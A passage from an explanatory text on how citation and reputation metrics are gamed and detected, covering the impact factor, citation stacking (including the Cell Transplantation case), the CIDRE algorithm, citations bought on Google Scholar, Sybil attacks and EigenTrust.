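Clarivate's *Journal Citation Reports Reference Guide* (2026) gives figures for two made-up journals. Journal A published 10 papers in the two years and received 10 citations, for an impact factor of 1.0. Journal B published 1,015 papers and received 4,810 citations, for 4.7. Ten more citations would double A's impact factor but add only 0.01 to B's, which would still appear as 4.7 because Clarivate rounds to one decimal place.

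Clarivate also ranks the journals in each subject and divides the ranking into quarters. In the guide's sample ranking of ten journals, the eighth has an impact factor of 0.9 and falls in the lowest quarter. If it had published ten papers, one more citation would bring it level with the seventh journal and lift it into the next quarter.

The impact factor's numerator includes citations to editorials and letters, but its denominator doesn't include the editorials and letters themselves. The editors of *PLoS Medicine* wrote in 2006 that their journal's expected impact factor varied between 11 and less than 3 as they discussed with the publisher of the reports which items to count. The publisher says it does not negotiate the denominator.

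### Weighting the citing journal

The Eigenfactor, which Carl Bergstrom, Jevin West and colleagues at the University of Washington introduced in 2007, applies the PageRank idea to the same citations. It counts how often each journal cited every other journal's papers from the previous five years, leaving out journals' citations to themselves. It then runs PageRank with the same damping factor of 0.85, except that the random surfer jumps more often to journals that publish more articles. A journal's Eigenfactor is its share of all these citations, weighted by how often the surfer visits the citing journals and scaled so that all journals' scores add up to 100.

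The Eigenfactor differs from the impact factor in two ways that matter for gaming. A citation from a journal that few others cite adds little, and a journal that adds 400 references to its pages only divides the same score differently. Large journals have higher Eigenfactors because they receive more citations in total. Dividing a journal's Eigenfactor by its share of all articles gives the Article Influence score, which averages 1 and is the closer equivalent of the impact factor.

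Excluding self-citations stops a journal from raising its score by citing itself, but two journals can still raise each other's scores, like the target pages of two allied link farms. If two journals of equal size cite only each other and no other journal cites them, each gets an Article Influence score of about 1, the same as an average journal. If self-citations counted, a single journal could get that score by citing only itself.

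### *Cell Transplantation*

The impact factor of the medical journal *Cell Transplantation* rose from 3.482 in 2006 to 6.204 in 2010. In April 2012 Phil Davis, a publishing consultant, traced much of the increase to two other journals, *Medical Science Monitor* and *The Scientific World Journal*, in a post on the blog The Scholarly Kitchen. Neither had cited *Cell Transplantation* before 2010, according to the *Journal Citation Reports*, but that year each published a review article with an unusual reference list.

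| Journal that published the review | All references | To *Cell Transplantation* | To the publishing journal | To anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Medical Science Monitor* | 490 | 445 | 44 | 1 |
| *The Scientific World Journal* | 124 | 96 | 26 | 2 |

All 541 citations to *Cell Transplantation*, and all 70 to the journals that published the reviews, went to papers from 2008 and 2009, the two years that counted towards 2010 impact factors. Without the 541 citations, *Cell Transplantation*'s impact factor would have been 4.082, so the two articles raised it by 52%. Kojaku, Livan and Masuda (2021), in *Detecting anomalous citation groups in journal networks*, put the increase at 25%, but Davis's figures don't support that. Davis's figures also imply that the journal had published only about 255 papers in those two years, which is why two articles could raise its impact factor so much.

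The first review had four authors, three of whom sat on the editorial board of *Cell Transplantation*. The fourth was the chief executive of a medical communications company. Two of those editors wrote the second review. *Medical Science Monitor* charged $1,100 to publish an article, or about $2.50 per citation.

*Cell Transplantation*'s self-citation rate would not have revealed this. The *Journal Citation Reports* showed only the total number of times each journal cited each other journal, without naming the articles. Davis noticed very large numbers in a long row of zeros, had a tip from a worried scientist, and then searched for the papers one by one. The editors had repeated the scheme in 2011, with 87 citations from a second review in *Medical Science Monitor* and 109 from one in *The Scientific World Journal*.

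Thomson Reuters, which owned the reports until 2016, commented under Davis's article that it already knew about the journal and was developing a way to find similar cases. In June 2012 it left all three journals out of the new impact factors. *The Scientific World Journal* retracted its two reviews, apparently the first retractions for citation manipulation, according to Retraction Watch (2012), a news site about retracted papers. The journal's publisher, Hindawi, dropped the editor who had accepted the reviews and imposed its standard sanctions on the authors, including a three-year ban on submitting to any Hindawi journal.

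Hindawi's Paul Peters objected to the word "cartel". He pointed out that neither of the other two journals had ever published an article with excessive citations to *The Scientific World Journal*, and blamed a group of *Cell Transplantation* editors who had exploited their seats on other boards. One reader replied that the journal had received citations in return from articles in its own pages, where nearly every reference that didn't go to *Cell Transplantation* went to *The Scientific World Journal*. The table supports the reader's point that the host journals also received citations, though far fewer, but it doesn't show whether anyone at those journals had agreed to the exchange.

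The suspension also hurt people who had taken no part in the trading. One researcher, whose paper *Cell Transplantation* had just accepted, wrote that they had submitted there partly because its impact factor was above 6. Another author complained of losing 60 points towards a promotion.

### Coercion and stacking

An editor can also get citations by asking for them instead of writing a review. In coerced citation, an editor presses authors, sometimes politely, to cite the editor's journal while their papers await a decision. According to a 2005 article by D. M. Mannino, the *American Journal of Respiratory and Critical Care Medicine* told authors invited to resubmit that they needed to compare their references with the journal's own "Year in Review" articles.

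Authors often comply because adding a reference takes almost no effort, while a rejection can delay publication by months. Two researchers described such requests in the discussion at Retraction Watch. One "laughed and did it". The other complied because a graduate student had put a lot of work into the manuscript, but resolved never to send that journal an invited review again. Davis (2017), in *Citation Cartel Or Editor Gone Rogue?*, drew attention to a more extreme case, in which an investigation documented how an editor had forced authors to cite the editor's journal and papers.

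A coerced citation looks ordinary in a link graph because it appears in a real paper alongside dozens of sincere references. No single article stands out the way the reviews in the *Cell Transplantation* case did.

Citation stacking is the neutral name for a pattern in which one journal, the donor, gives another, the recipient, an unusually large number of citations concentrated in the two years that count toward the recipient's impact factor. Thomson Reuters began screening for it in 2012. According to Times Higher Education's *Research Intelligence*, Marie McVeigh, director of the company's Journal Citation Reports, defined it as an anomalous exchange in which one journal cites another to an inordinate, sometimes exclusive, degree. In 2013 the screening found a ring of four Brazilian journals that had published seven review papers in 2011 heavily citing the four journals' recent research.

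The company avoids the word "cartel" because it implies a deliberate agreement. A case that Davis examined in The Scholarly Kitchen (2016) shows how hard an agreement is to establish. *Applied Clinical Informatics* supplied 39% of the 2015 citations to *Methods of Information in Medicine*, and 86% of those were to papers from the previous two years. Many of these citations came from four papers by Lehmann and Haux, two editors who each sat on the boards of both journals. The papers studied what the two journals had recently published, and they cited every article they studied.

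The publisher called the effect unintentional, and Davis did not dispute that, but he found the practice odd. A paper can analyze a set of articles without citing each one, and a study of *PNAS* done the same way would need more than 8,000 references. The editors could also have chosen articles outside the two-year window or listed them in an appendix. Thomson Reuters rejected the publisher's appeal, even though the publisher offered to leave the four papers out of the calculation. The editors apologized.

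### How CIDRE finds unusual groups

Checking pairs of journals can miss larger groups that trade citations. If ten journals each supplied 2% of every other member's citations, no pair would stand out, yet each journal would get 18% of its citations from the group. Looking for tightly linked groups doesn't work either, because journals in the same field cite one another heavily for good reasons.

Kojaku and colleagues designed an algorithm, CIDRE (for "citation donors and recipients"), that estimates how many citations to expect given journals' fields and sizes, then looks for groups of journals among the citations in excess of that estimate. They applied it to Microsoft Academic Graph, a database with about 232 million papers in 48,821 journals. For each year from 2000 to 2019, they drew a network in which each link is weighted by the number of times one journal cited papers that another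 had published in the previous two years.

The expected number comes from a null model, a random network that keeps some features of the real one. The researchers first sorted the journals into blocks that cite in similar ways, which correspond roughly to research fields. The null model preserves, on average, the number of citations between blocks and the number that each journal gives and receives. The expected number of citations from journal *i* to journal *j* is

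λ(i,j) = (citations from *i*'s block to *j*'s block) × (*i*'s share of all citations its block gives) × (*j*'s share of all citations its block receives).

Suppose that 60,000 citations pass between journals in one field, and that journal *i* makes 1% of them and journal *j* receives 2%. The null model then expects 12 citations from *i* to *j*. A count of 15 is unremarkable, because 15 or more would occur by chance about 23% of the time. Thirty or more would occur about once in 100,000 times.

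In the second step, CIDRE deletes every link whose citation count could be due to chance under the null model, after correcting for the many links tested. It also deletes a link unless more than half of all citations from the one journal to the other, counting cited papers of any age, fall in the two-year window. The method treats any expected count below 1 as 1, so that single citations between unrelated journals do not count as excessive.

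Next, CIDRE puts every journal in the network into one group and gives each journal two scores. A journal's donor score is the fraction of the citations it gives that are excessive and go to other journals in the group. Its recipient score is the fraction of the citations it receives that are excessive and come from those journals. CIDRE removes each journal whose scores are both below 0.15, recalculates the scores of the journals it was linked to, and repeats until no more journals drop out.

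The repetition matters because removing one journal can cause others to drop out. A journal that receives 10% of its citations from one suspicious donor and 8% from another has a recipient score of 18% and stays in. If the second donor drops out, the score falls to 10%, and the journal drops out too unless it is also a donor. Its removal may then cause the first donor to drop out.

Finally, CIDRE divides the remaining journals into groups connected by excessive citations, and keeps the groups with more than 50 citations among their members. The researchers chose the threshold of 0.15 because every recipient that the *Journal Citation Reports* had suspended for stacking received at least 15% of its citations from its donors.

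### What CIDRE found

CIDRE found 184 groups between 2010 and 2019, with four journals each on average. To test it, Kojaku and colleagues used the 55 journals that the *Journal Citation Reports* had suspended for exchanging citations in pairs, which they merged into 22 groups. CIDRE detected 12 of the 22, 11 of them by the year of suspension and 10 before the reports did. It detected no group more than a year after its suspension, which suggests that the journals had stopped exchanging citations.

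Three standard algorithms for finding communities in networks matched none of the 22, although they produced at least three times as many groups as CIDRE. Two of the algorithms still matched none when the researchers restricted them to groups of about the right size.

CIDRE missed some of the suspended groups because of gaps in Microsoft Academic Graph, particularly for retracted papers. It missed the *Cell Transplantation* group because the database had dropped the retracted reviews along with their citations. When the researchers put the papers back, CIDRE found the group. For three other missed groups, the database held no citations between the journals in the years before their suspension. But the suspended groups are an incomplete list of manipulation, so the test gives little indication of how many of the other groups CIDRE found deserve suspicion.

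Of the 184 groups, 159 had never been suspended from the reports. In 93 of these, more than a fifth of the citations inside the group came from a single paper or author, and in another 19, more than a fifth went to a single paper or author. Of the rest, 26 had journals that shared at least one editorial board member, and 21 had none of these features. Citations within the group raised the impact factors of some member journals by 17% to 130%.

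### The crystallography journals

In 2017 CIDRE flagged four crystallography journals. Two of them, *IUCrData* and *Acta Crystallographica Section E*, had cited one paper in *Acta Crystallographica Section C* 594 times. This was 94% of their citations to *Section C* in the two-year window. Without them, *Section C*'s impact factor would have been 22% lower.

The paper, "Crystal structure refinement with SHELXL", describes a program that crystallographers commonly use to work out the structure of a crystal. Both donor journals required authors who had used the program to cite the paper. The International Union of Crystallography publishes all three journals. In the link graph this is a clear case of stacking, but the authors had used the software, and asking them to credit it is good practice. Kojaku and colleagues found nothing that points to bad faith.

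The impact factor is still misleading, because readers take it as a sign of the standing of all the journal's papers, and a fifth of it came from one program's popularity. CIDRE can show that a small group of journals accounts for an improbable share of a journal's citations, but not why.

A second group, from 2019, has almost the same shape. Two surgery journals cited a paper in the *International Journal of Surgery* 483 times, and removing those citations would lower that journal's impact factor by 20%. The paper sets out how to report surgical cases, and both donor journals required authors to cite it. In this case the paper's author was managing and executive editor of both the recipient and one of the donors, and those two journals shared 79 editors. The donors had cited an earlier version of the guideline, from 2016, more than 550 times in each of the previous two years. The 2018 version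 entered the two-year window as the old one left it. These facts make a motive easier to imagine, though reporting guidelines need revising and authors who follow one have a reason to cite it. The citation requirement and the shared editors don't appear in the link graph, and the researchers found them by reading submission guidelines and lists of editors.

Other groups look more clearly innocent or more clearly suspicious. The *Keats-Shelley Journal* publishes an annual bibliography, and the one for 2015 ran to 42 pages, 40 of them references. It supplied at least 57% of the impact factors of seven literary journals, but it seems unlikely to have been meant to cheat anyone. In a more suspicious case, 52 papers in one mathematics journal cited recent papers in another that had the same chief editor. Of the 126 people who wrote the 52 papers, 107 had never cited the second journal before.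 Coercion would produce roughly this pattern, with the citations spread across many authors and papers, but the researchers did not ask the authors why they had cited the journal.

Kojaku and colleagues list innocent causes that could produce such groups, including geographical closeness and editors' preferences, and warn against using CIDRE to make decisions automatically. They suggest raising the 0.15 threshold to pick out the tightest groups for people to check first. Each check takes work outside the data, and networks of individual authors, where people also buy citations and inflate their profiles, are far larger than networks of journals.

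### Losing an impact factor

When a journal's citations distort its impact factor, Clarivate withholds the figure for a year, whatever the motive. It notifies the publisher beforehand and allows an appeal based on data. The journal stays in the company's Web of Science index, although Clarivate may review whether it still belongs there. In a comment on Retraction Watch's *Truly devastating* (2023), the company denied that withholding the figure is a punishment and wrote that nobody should judge a journal by one metric.

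To detect excessive self-citation, Clarivate ranks the journals in each subject with and without their citations to themselves and measures how far each one moves. Clarivate's *Journals Suppressed from 2024 JCR Data (2025 release)* (2025) gives the figures behind each decision. Self-citations made up 92% of the citations in the impact factor of *Media Education* and 64% for the *Jordan Journal of Mechanical and Industrial Engineering*, where they shifted the journal's rank by 43%. To detect stacking, Clarivate looks at the donor's share of the recipient's citations and at how many of the donor's citations to the recipient fall in the two-year window. *Genetic Resources and Crop Evolution* supplied 31% of the citations in the impact factor of the *Asian Journal of Agriculture and Biology*, and 83% of all its citations to that journal fell in the window. The two 2010 reviews supplied about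 34% of the citations in the impact factor of *Cell Transplantation*.

The table shows how many journals lost their impact factors in 2018 and from 2020 to 2026. The 2026 figure comes from *Sesión D5*, a Clarivate training session (Delgado, 2026), and the others come from The Scholarly Kitchen (2018) and Retraction Watch (2024, 2025).

| Release | Journals suspended | Reason, where known |
|---|---|---|
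| 2018 | 20 | 14 self-citation, 6 stacking |
| 2020 | 33 | All self-citation |
| 2021 | 10 | |
| 2022 | 3 | |
| 2023 | 4 | |
| 2024 | 17 | |
| 2025 | 20 | 16 self-citation, 4 stacking |
| 2026 | 8 | |

The eight in 2026 were among 22,643 journals, or about one in 2,800. The yearly changes are a poor guide to the amount of manipulation, because the rules and the list of journals changed too. In 2020 Clarivate began to compare self-citation within each subject and to count the citations a journal gives as well as those it receives. In 2024 it included about 7,200 additional journals, which a spokesperson gave as one reason for that year's increase. Clarivate can also publish an expression of concern about a problem that its suspension rules don't cover. Retraction Watch (2020) reported that five journals on bone research received one in 2018. Four of them lost their impact factors the next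 year, and all five were back by 2020.

Some editors object to having their journals compared with the norm for their subject. In 2024 Clarivate suspended a journal on the economics of climate change because its citations were unusual for an economics journal. According to Pesquisa FAPESP, its editor, Mendelsohn, replied that such work has to draw on natural science and that the journal would not change its policy. After a geology journal lost its impact factor for self-citation in 2016, a researcher in the field looked up the articles that cited one of its most popular papers. Many were in the same journal, and all seemed relevant. Authors in a small specialty may publish in one journal and read it closely, and a rule based only on percentages will not distinguish them from a cartel.

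Clarivate suspends both the donor and the recipient in citation stacking, even though a journal doesn't control who cites it. An outsider could in principle damage a rival with unwanted citations, as competitors could damage a site with bad links after Google's Penguin update. Clarivate's criteria offer some protection because they include a search for articles in the donor journal that cite the recipient almost exclusively. The publisher can also appeal.

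Clarivate's newest rule, in effect since the 2025 release, leaves citations to and from retracted papers out of the impact factor's numerator but still counts the retracted papers in the denominator. In the guide's example, journal A loses two of its ten citations and falls from 1.0 to 0.8, while journal B loses four of 4,810 and stays at 4.7. The change affected 1% of journals in 2025, and none of them lost its impact factor. A retraction counts only if it is on record by December 31 of the year the data cover. *The Scientific World Journal* retracted its reviews from 2010 and 2011 in the middle of 2012, so the rule would not have changed either year's impact factor.

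## Citations for sale on Google Scholar

Clarivate calculates impact factors from a fixed list of journals, so a forger has to get an article into one of them before its references count. Google Scholar, Google's free search engine for academic literature, instead crawls the web for documents that look like scholarly papers, including drafts on preprint servers (sites where authors post papers without peer review). Each reference it recognizes in these documents adds one to the cited work's citation count, so anyone who can put a suitable document online can create citations.

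Researchers can also create a public Scholar profile showing their total citations and their h-index, the largest number h such that h of their papers have at least h citations each. Ten papers with ten citations each give an h-index of 10, while a single paper with a hundred citations gives an h-index of 1. The measure was meant to reward steady work over a single highly cited paper, but a forger can inflate it with few documents because one reference list can name all of an author's papers. If 20 documents each cite the same 20 papers, they produce 400 citations and an h-index of 20.

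Neither figure depends on who is citing, so on a Scholar profile a citation from a file that somebody uploaded last week counts as much as one from *Nature*. TrustRank, by contrast, gives a score of zero to a group of new pages that link only to one another.

### Invented authors

In 2010 Cyril Labbé, a computer scientist in Grenoble, used software that writes nonsense computer science papers to give an invented researcher, Ike Antkare, about a hundred publications that cited one another. Google Scholar's data gave Antkare an h-index of 94, higher than Albert Einstein's. Two years later Emilio Delgado López-Cózar and two colleagues in Spain put six fake papers on a university website, whose references raised the citation counts on real researchers' profiles. In 2024 a cat named Larry Richardson became the most cited cat on Google Scholar, with a dozen nonsense papers under his name and more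 than 130 citations from other nonsense papers.

These experiments proved that the count was easy to forge, but not whether working scientists were forging it or whether the people who hire scientists consider it. *Google Scholar is manipulatable* (Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examined both questions. *Scientific Reports* published the study in February 2025 as *Citation manipulation through citation mills and pre-print servers*.

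In May 2023 the researchers, most of them at New York University Abu Dhabi, emailed more than 30,000 faculty members at ten of the world's highest-ranked universities. Most of those who replied said they consider citation counts when they evaluate candidates for jobs or promotion. Of these, over 60% get the counts mainly from Google Scholar. Faculty in the social sciences and in computing, engineering and mathematics rely on it more than natural scientists do. Only 574 people replied, fewer than 2%, and those who care about metrics may have been more likely to reply, so the percentages are rough. But Scholar's counts would still matter to candidates even if the true figures were much lower.

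### Profiles with a sudden jump

To look for forged counts, the researchers collected about 1.6 million Scholar profiles, starting from two team members' profiles and following co-author lists up to ten steps away. They kept people who had at least 200 citations and ten publications, and whose yearly citations had once jumped at least tenfold, if that jump made up at least a quarter of their total. That left 1,016 people.

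They then counted how many of an author's papers each document cited. The number was three or fewer in about 95% of cases and 18 or more in about 0.1%. They examined by hand the 114 authors who had received 18 or more citations from a single document. They then picked five of the most extreme cases, excluding documents the authors had written themselves, and matched each with a similar author in the same line of research.

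In their best year, the five had on average 96% fewer citations on Scopus, a database that covers only journals its reviewers have approved, than on Google Scholar. The matched authors had 43% fewer, so some gap is normal, but not one that large. One of the five received 45 references from each of the ten documents that cited them most, and all ten cited the same 45 papers. The researchers read 50 documents that cited the five, and 18 of them listed the author's works in the bibliography without mentioning any in the main text. One of these was two pages long and cited a single source in its text, while its bibliography listed 29 papers by the suspicious author.

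The study doesn't estimate how many Scholar profiles contain forged citations. The researchers wanted a few clear examples, and their first filter would have missed anyone who added citations gradually.

Google Scholar makes this kind of forgery hard to spot because it lists the documents that cite a paper, but not the references in a document. The researchers found a three-page, double-spaced paper that cited one author 167 times. Someone starting from that author's profile would have to compare the lists of citing documents for all 167 papers to notice that the same short paper appears in every list.

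### Fifty citations for $300

The researchers then repeated Labbé's experiment, using ChatGPT to write 20 articles about fake news. They listed an invented person at an invented university as an author and had the articles cite only one another. They could not post the articles on the preprint server arXiv, because it requires new users to have an email address from a research institution or an endorsement from another scientist. Two other preprint servers, Authorea and OSF, accepted the articles after two days, and ResearchGate, a social network for scientists, did so immediately.

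Scholar gave the invented author 380 citations and an h-index of 19, the same figures that 20 papers produce if each cites the other 19. This made the author Scholar's 36th most cited scientist in the field of "Fake News". Some of the articles also cited nonexistent papers attributed to the author, and Scholar listed those papers and counted the citations to them. Authorea deleted the account and its articles two weeks later, but the citations stayed on Scholar. Of the documents citing the five suspicious authors, 32% had also disappeared from the servers that hosted them, but Scholar still counted their citations.

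The team had also found a seller through a ResearchGate account that hosted many of the papers citing one of the five authors. The account belonged to a website with an "H-index & Citations Booster" service. Posing as the invented author, the researchers wrote to the address on the site, and a vendor replied on WhatsApp, offering 50 citations for $300 or 100 for $500. The vendor said the citations would come from 22 peer-reviewed journals, 14 of them in Scopus, and some from well-known publishers such as Springer and Elsevier.

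The researchers paid $300 for 50 citations, or $6 each, and gave the vendor ten of the invented author's papers to be cited. Four articles citing those papers appeared on Google Scholar after 33 days and a fifth after 40, within the 45 days the vendor had promised. Together, the five articles supplied all 50 citations. The citations to *Cell Transplantation* had cost less, but that scheme needed editors who could write a review and get it published.

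Four of the five articles appeared one after another in the same special issue of a journal that mainly publishes chemistry. They discussed the politics of fake news, while other articles in the issue covered family policy, education and Islamic psychology. Two of the five didn't cite any of their listed references in the text, and the other three left out between 69% and 90% of theirs. There were other customers too. One real author received the same 18 citations from all five articles, and another received the same 23 from three of them. When the researchers compared the reference lists of everything the journal had published in the first half of 2023, they found 11 authors with suspicious blocks of repeated citations.

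### Measuring how bunched the citations are

A citation graph doesn't show which citations were bought, but sellers save work by putting many citations to the same buyer in each document, and the graph does show that pattern. Ibrahim and colleagues proposed measuring it with the citation concentration index, or c²-index. An author's c²-index is the largest n such that n documents each cite the author at least n times. Multiplying it by the share of the author's citations that come from those documents gives an adjusted index. If 40 documents each cite an author at least 40 times, and those documents supply a tenth of the author's citations, the adjusted index is 4.

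The adjustment protects famous scientists, who are often cited several times in one paper but also receive thousands of single citations. In Microsoft Academic Graph, the database that Kojaku and colleagues used for journals, no Nobel laureate scored above 2, while 485 scientists scored 5 or more. The 485 included all four people the researchers checked because of earlier public scandals over peer review, self-citation or publishing in a journal they edited. Four hand-picked cases are a weak test, though, and the researchers warn that a pioneer in a small field could also score high.

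The index would also miss many ordinary customers. If five articles each cite ten of a buyer's papers, those 50 citations give a c²-index of 5. If the buyer has no other citations, the adjusted index is also 5, which is extremely high. If the buyer already has 1,000 citations from documents that each cite one of their papers, the 50 make up less than 5% of the total and the adjusted index drops to about 0.24. A seller could also lower the c²-index to 1 by spreading the 50 citations over 50 articles, and a person no longer has to write those articles.

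### Google's response

Google Scholar didn't remove the invented author's profile or ask for any verification, although the university on it did not exist and all 380 of the original citations came from the author's own papers. In *Google Scholar is (still) doing nothing about citation manipulation* (May 2025), Reese Richardson, who studies scientific fraud, reported that Google removed the citations given to Larry the cat as a joke within a week of the press coverage, but left in place all the citations from fake papers that he and others had exposed as purchases a year earlier. Google gave reporters no comment.

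By then sellers were advertising openly. In April 2025 Richardson saw an offer of 100 citations for $300 in a WhatsApp group, with a link to the profile of an apparent customer whose yearly citations had risen from 135 to 1,223. Some of these citations came from irrelevant articles in Web of Science-indexed journals from the largest publishers. Many others came from two journals that Richardson judged to be plainly fake. One article in these journals was dated 2015 but discussed ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022. Another, on building foundations, cited literary criticism by one author in ten of its 25 references.

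Richardson downloaded the 385 different articles on the two journals' websites and extracted their references with a rough script. About 3,000 references appeared in more than one article, so Richardson inferred that the operation had served dozens, perhaps hundreds, of customers. The articles had reached Scholar through PhilPapers, a catalogue of philosophy papers. Google's AI-written search summaries also cited some of them. PhilPapers deleted all the articles from the two journals within a week of Richardson's post.

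Richardson wants Google to remove citation counts from profiles and subject pages. That would remove the number buyers pay to raise, but hiring committees would probably turn to another number. Richardson's example included bought citations in Web of Science journals, so switching to a selective index would raise the price of citations without ending the sales.

### Cheap text

Language models have made it very easy to produce documents that cite other work. Elle O'Brien, a data scientist at the University of Michigan, found a fake article while checking Scholar for recent citations of her work. According to The Scientist's *Fake Authors, Real Citations*, that article led her and two colleagues to a network of articles on preprint servers in which language models had reworded real papers. The articles seem designed to raise the citation counts of the people they cite. Retraction Watch's *A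 citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles* adds that nobody knows who uploaded them, and that the researchers who benefit most deny any involvement and say they reported the articles to publishers themselves. They may be telling the truth, since authors, like journals, can't control who cites them.

Paper mills, businesses that write and sell research papers, increasingly sell citations instead, in packages of 10, 25 or 50. *Citation manipulation is on the rise*, from ALPSP, a trade association of scholarly publishers, suggests that this is because authors who can generate a paper themselves no longer need to buy one.

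Language models also invent references by accident. According to the ALPSP article, one in 458 papers had at least one fabricated reference in 2025, and one in 277 did in the first seven weeks of 2026, an increase of about two-thirds. The 2026 figure covers papers in PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical research, according to a headline in Retraction Watch's weekly digest. If a model attaches a real scientist's name to a plausible made-up title, it could raise that scientist's citation count without anyone intending it, since Google Scholar has credited an invented author with papers that existed only in bibliographies. The ALPSP article may therefore be wrong that such references benefit only the author who saved time.

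### Checking the most cited researchers

Clarivate's annual list of Highly Cited Researchers shows how much checking a citation count can require, even in a selective index. The list feeds into the Academic Ranking of World Universities, so both universities and individuals gain from a place on it. Clarivate starts with papers from the last 11 years that rank in the top 1% by citations for their field and year. It drops retracted papers and papers with more than 30 authors, and the researchers who wrote the rest become candidates. It then screens the candidates with statistical tests and human reviewers.

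Clarivate screens candidates for heavy self-citation and for publishing several papers a week over long periods. It also questions candidates who get more than half their citations from co-authors or whose highly cited papers are mostly reviews. It rejects anyone whom a university, publisher or government agency has formally found guilty of misconduct.

| List | Candidates excluded |
|---|---|
| 2021 | about 300 (4.5%) |
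| 2022 | about 550 |
| 2023 | about 1,000 |
| 2024 | 2,045 (about 23%) |
| 2025 | about 2,400 |

The figures for 2021 and 2024 come from Clarivate's *The continuing evolution of the Highly Cited Researchers list*, and the others from Retraction Watch's *Why misconduct could keep scientists from earning Highly Cited Researcher designations* (2022) and *Math is back as Clarivate boosts integrity markers* (2025). In 2022 Clarivate told Retraction Watch it was worried that the problem might affect perhaps 10% of the people its algorithm identified within a few years. In 2024 it excluded more than 20% of them, and in 2025 it excluded about one person for every three it named.

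Some of the increase came from filters that Clarivate added, rather than from more cheating. Clarivate says in *Celebrating excellence, elevating integrity standards* that an exclusion may only mean that a researcher's citations come from too narrow a circle. Of the 2025 exclusions, 432 were for publishing too much, which some laboratory heads do by putting their names on everything their staff write. Clarivate's *Highly Cited Researchers 2026* (2026) gives no total for exclusions, but reports that the company now sets a separate output limit for each field, which let in more clinical researchers.

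Mathematics caused the most trouble. Mathematicians cite little and work on many separate topics, so a small group that cites its own members can crowd out everyone else. Clarivate dropped the field from its list in 2023 after one topic came to dominate it, and restored it in 2025 with 65 names. It now screens the papers before it looks for candidates. It also asked the mathematician Domingo Docampo to run the candidates through an algorithm that weights each citation by the quality of its source, as Pinski and Narin did for journals, and the results of the two methods agreed.

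Since 2025, before compiling each new list, Clarivate has also removed the highly cited papers of researchers it previously excluded. This opened places for others, and the share of researchers who kept their place from one year to the next fell from around 70% to 60%.

Clarivate doesn't publish its thresholds, because people could then stay just below them. Clarivate also says in its FAQ, *Highly Cited Researchers* (2026), that it can't respond to requests to review individual cases. Unlike a journal that loses its impact factor, a researcher missing from the list can't appeal or tell whether the reason was suspicion, a narrow readership or too few papers.

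The secrecy may not stop buyers. The test for citations from co-authors favors people with many citations from strangers, which are what the mills sell. Clarivate does look for unusual sources at the journal level, which could expose a batch of purchased citations from one special issue. But a buyer who spreads the purchases over many approved journals would look much like a researcher with a wide following.

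## Fake identities in file-sharing and social networks

A forged citation has to appear in a document, and the vendor in the Google Scholar experiment charged $6 per citation. In networks whose members rate or befriend one another directly, a forger needs only accounts. Koll, Schwarzmaier and colleagues report in *Thank You For Being A Friend*, a 2017 study of fake accounts on social networks, that these sold for as little as 2 to 10 cents each on underground markets. Every account can rate others, so a person with a thousand accounts can rate the same member a thousand times.

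### One machine, many identities

In a Sybil attack, one person or computer poses as many. The name comes from a 1973 book about a woman diagnosed with multiple personalities. *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper by Douceur at Microsoft Research, examined whether a network can prevent such attacks without an authority that certifies identities. Some systems store copies of a file on several strangers' computers in case one of them fails or cheats. If one machine is posing as all of those computers, the extra copies give no protection.

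Without an authority to verify identities, a computer can test strangers itself. It might give each newcomer one minute to solve a puzzle that would take the weakest honest machine the full minute. An attacker whose machine is 100 times as fast can then pass as 100 newcomers. The computer also has to test everyone at the same time, or the attacker can solve one puzzle after another, under a new name each time, without limit.

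A computer can also accept newcomers that others vouch for, but this makes the problem worse. If ten vouchers are enough, an attacker who gets ten identities accepted can use them to vouch for any number of others. Even an attacker with the weakest machine can cheat if the honest computers run their tests at different times. With 1,000 honest computers and ten vouchers required, the attacker divides the computers into 100 groups of ten and presents a different identity to each group in turn. Each group then vouches for the identity it tested, so all 1,000 computers accept all 100 identities.

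Douceur concluded that a large network can't meet the conditions that would rule out the attack, such as nearly equal resources for all participants and simultaneous tests across the whole system. Some systems that seemed to work without an authority implicitly relied on one. A storage system that identified computers by their internet addresses, for example, depended on the body that allocates the addresses. Puzzles and fees don't stop an attacker, but they limit how many false identities the attacker can create with a given amount of computing power or money.

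### EigenTrust

In the early 2000s, people swapped files over peer-to-peer networks such as Gnutella, in which users' computers (peers) download directly from one another. Some peers answered almost any request with a damaged or fake file. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina's *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (2003) proposed scoring the peers rather than the files, because one malicious peer can produce any number of bad files.

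Each peer first rates the peers it has downloaded from by subtracting the number of bad downloads from the number of good ones. It replaces negative results with zero, then divides each rating by the total so that its ratings add up to 1. Without this normalization, a malicious peer could give an accomplice a rating of a million. The drawback of replacing negative results with zero is that a known cheat gets the same rating as a stranger.

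A peer learns about peers it has never dealt with by asking the ones it knows and weighting each answer by how much it trusts the source. It can then ask their acquaintances, and so on. After enough rounds, every peer arrives at the same scores.

This is the random surfer again, now following ratings instead of links, and a group of peers that rate only one another can trap it. Kamvar and colleagues therefore used a restart set of pre-trusted peers, for example the network's designers and first users. If v(i,j) is the share of its rating that peer i gives to peer j, the trust score of j is

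t(j) = (1 − c) × p(j) + c × [sum over all i of t(i) × v(i,j)],

where c is the damping factor and p(j) is the chance that the surfer restarts at j. If there are three pre-trusted peers, p is one third for each of them and zero for everyone else. A peer that has rated nobody counts as trusting the pre-trusted peers. In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds.

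The table shows a network of five peers, with c = 0.85. P is the pre-trusted peer, A and B are honest, and X and Y are accomplices who rate only each other. B once got a good file from X.

| Peer | Ratings it gives | Score if the surfer restarts anywhere | Score if the surfer restarts only at P |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | A 0.75, B 0.25 | 0.210 | 0.418 |
| A | P 0.5, B 0.5 | 0.164 | 0.266 |
| B | P 0.9, X 0.1 | 0.144 | 0.202 |
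| X | Y 1 | 0.244 | 0.062 |
| Y | X 1 | 0.238 | 0.053 |

The accomplices rank first and second if the surfer may restart anywhere, but last if it restarts only at P. In that case, they would score zero without B's rating. Colluding still helps a little, since X receives 0.017 from B and ends up with 3.6 times that, the same multiplier that the target of a link farm gets.

A network without a central computer also needs a way to choose which peers compute the scores. Kamvar and colleagues assigned several other peers to compute each peer's score and settle disagreements by majority vote. A mathematical function that nobody can manipulate chose these peers. Colluding peers could sway the votes if they made up more than 40% of the network. The simulations did not test this risk and assumed that the computed scores were correct.

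### What the simulations showed

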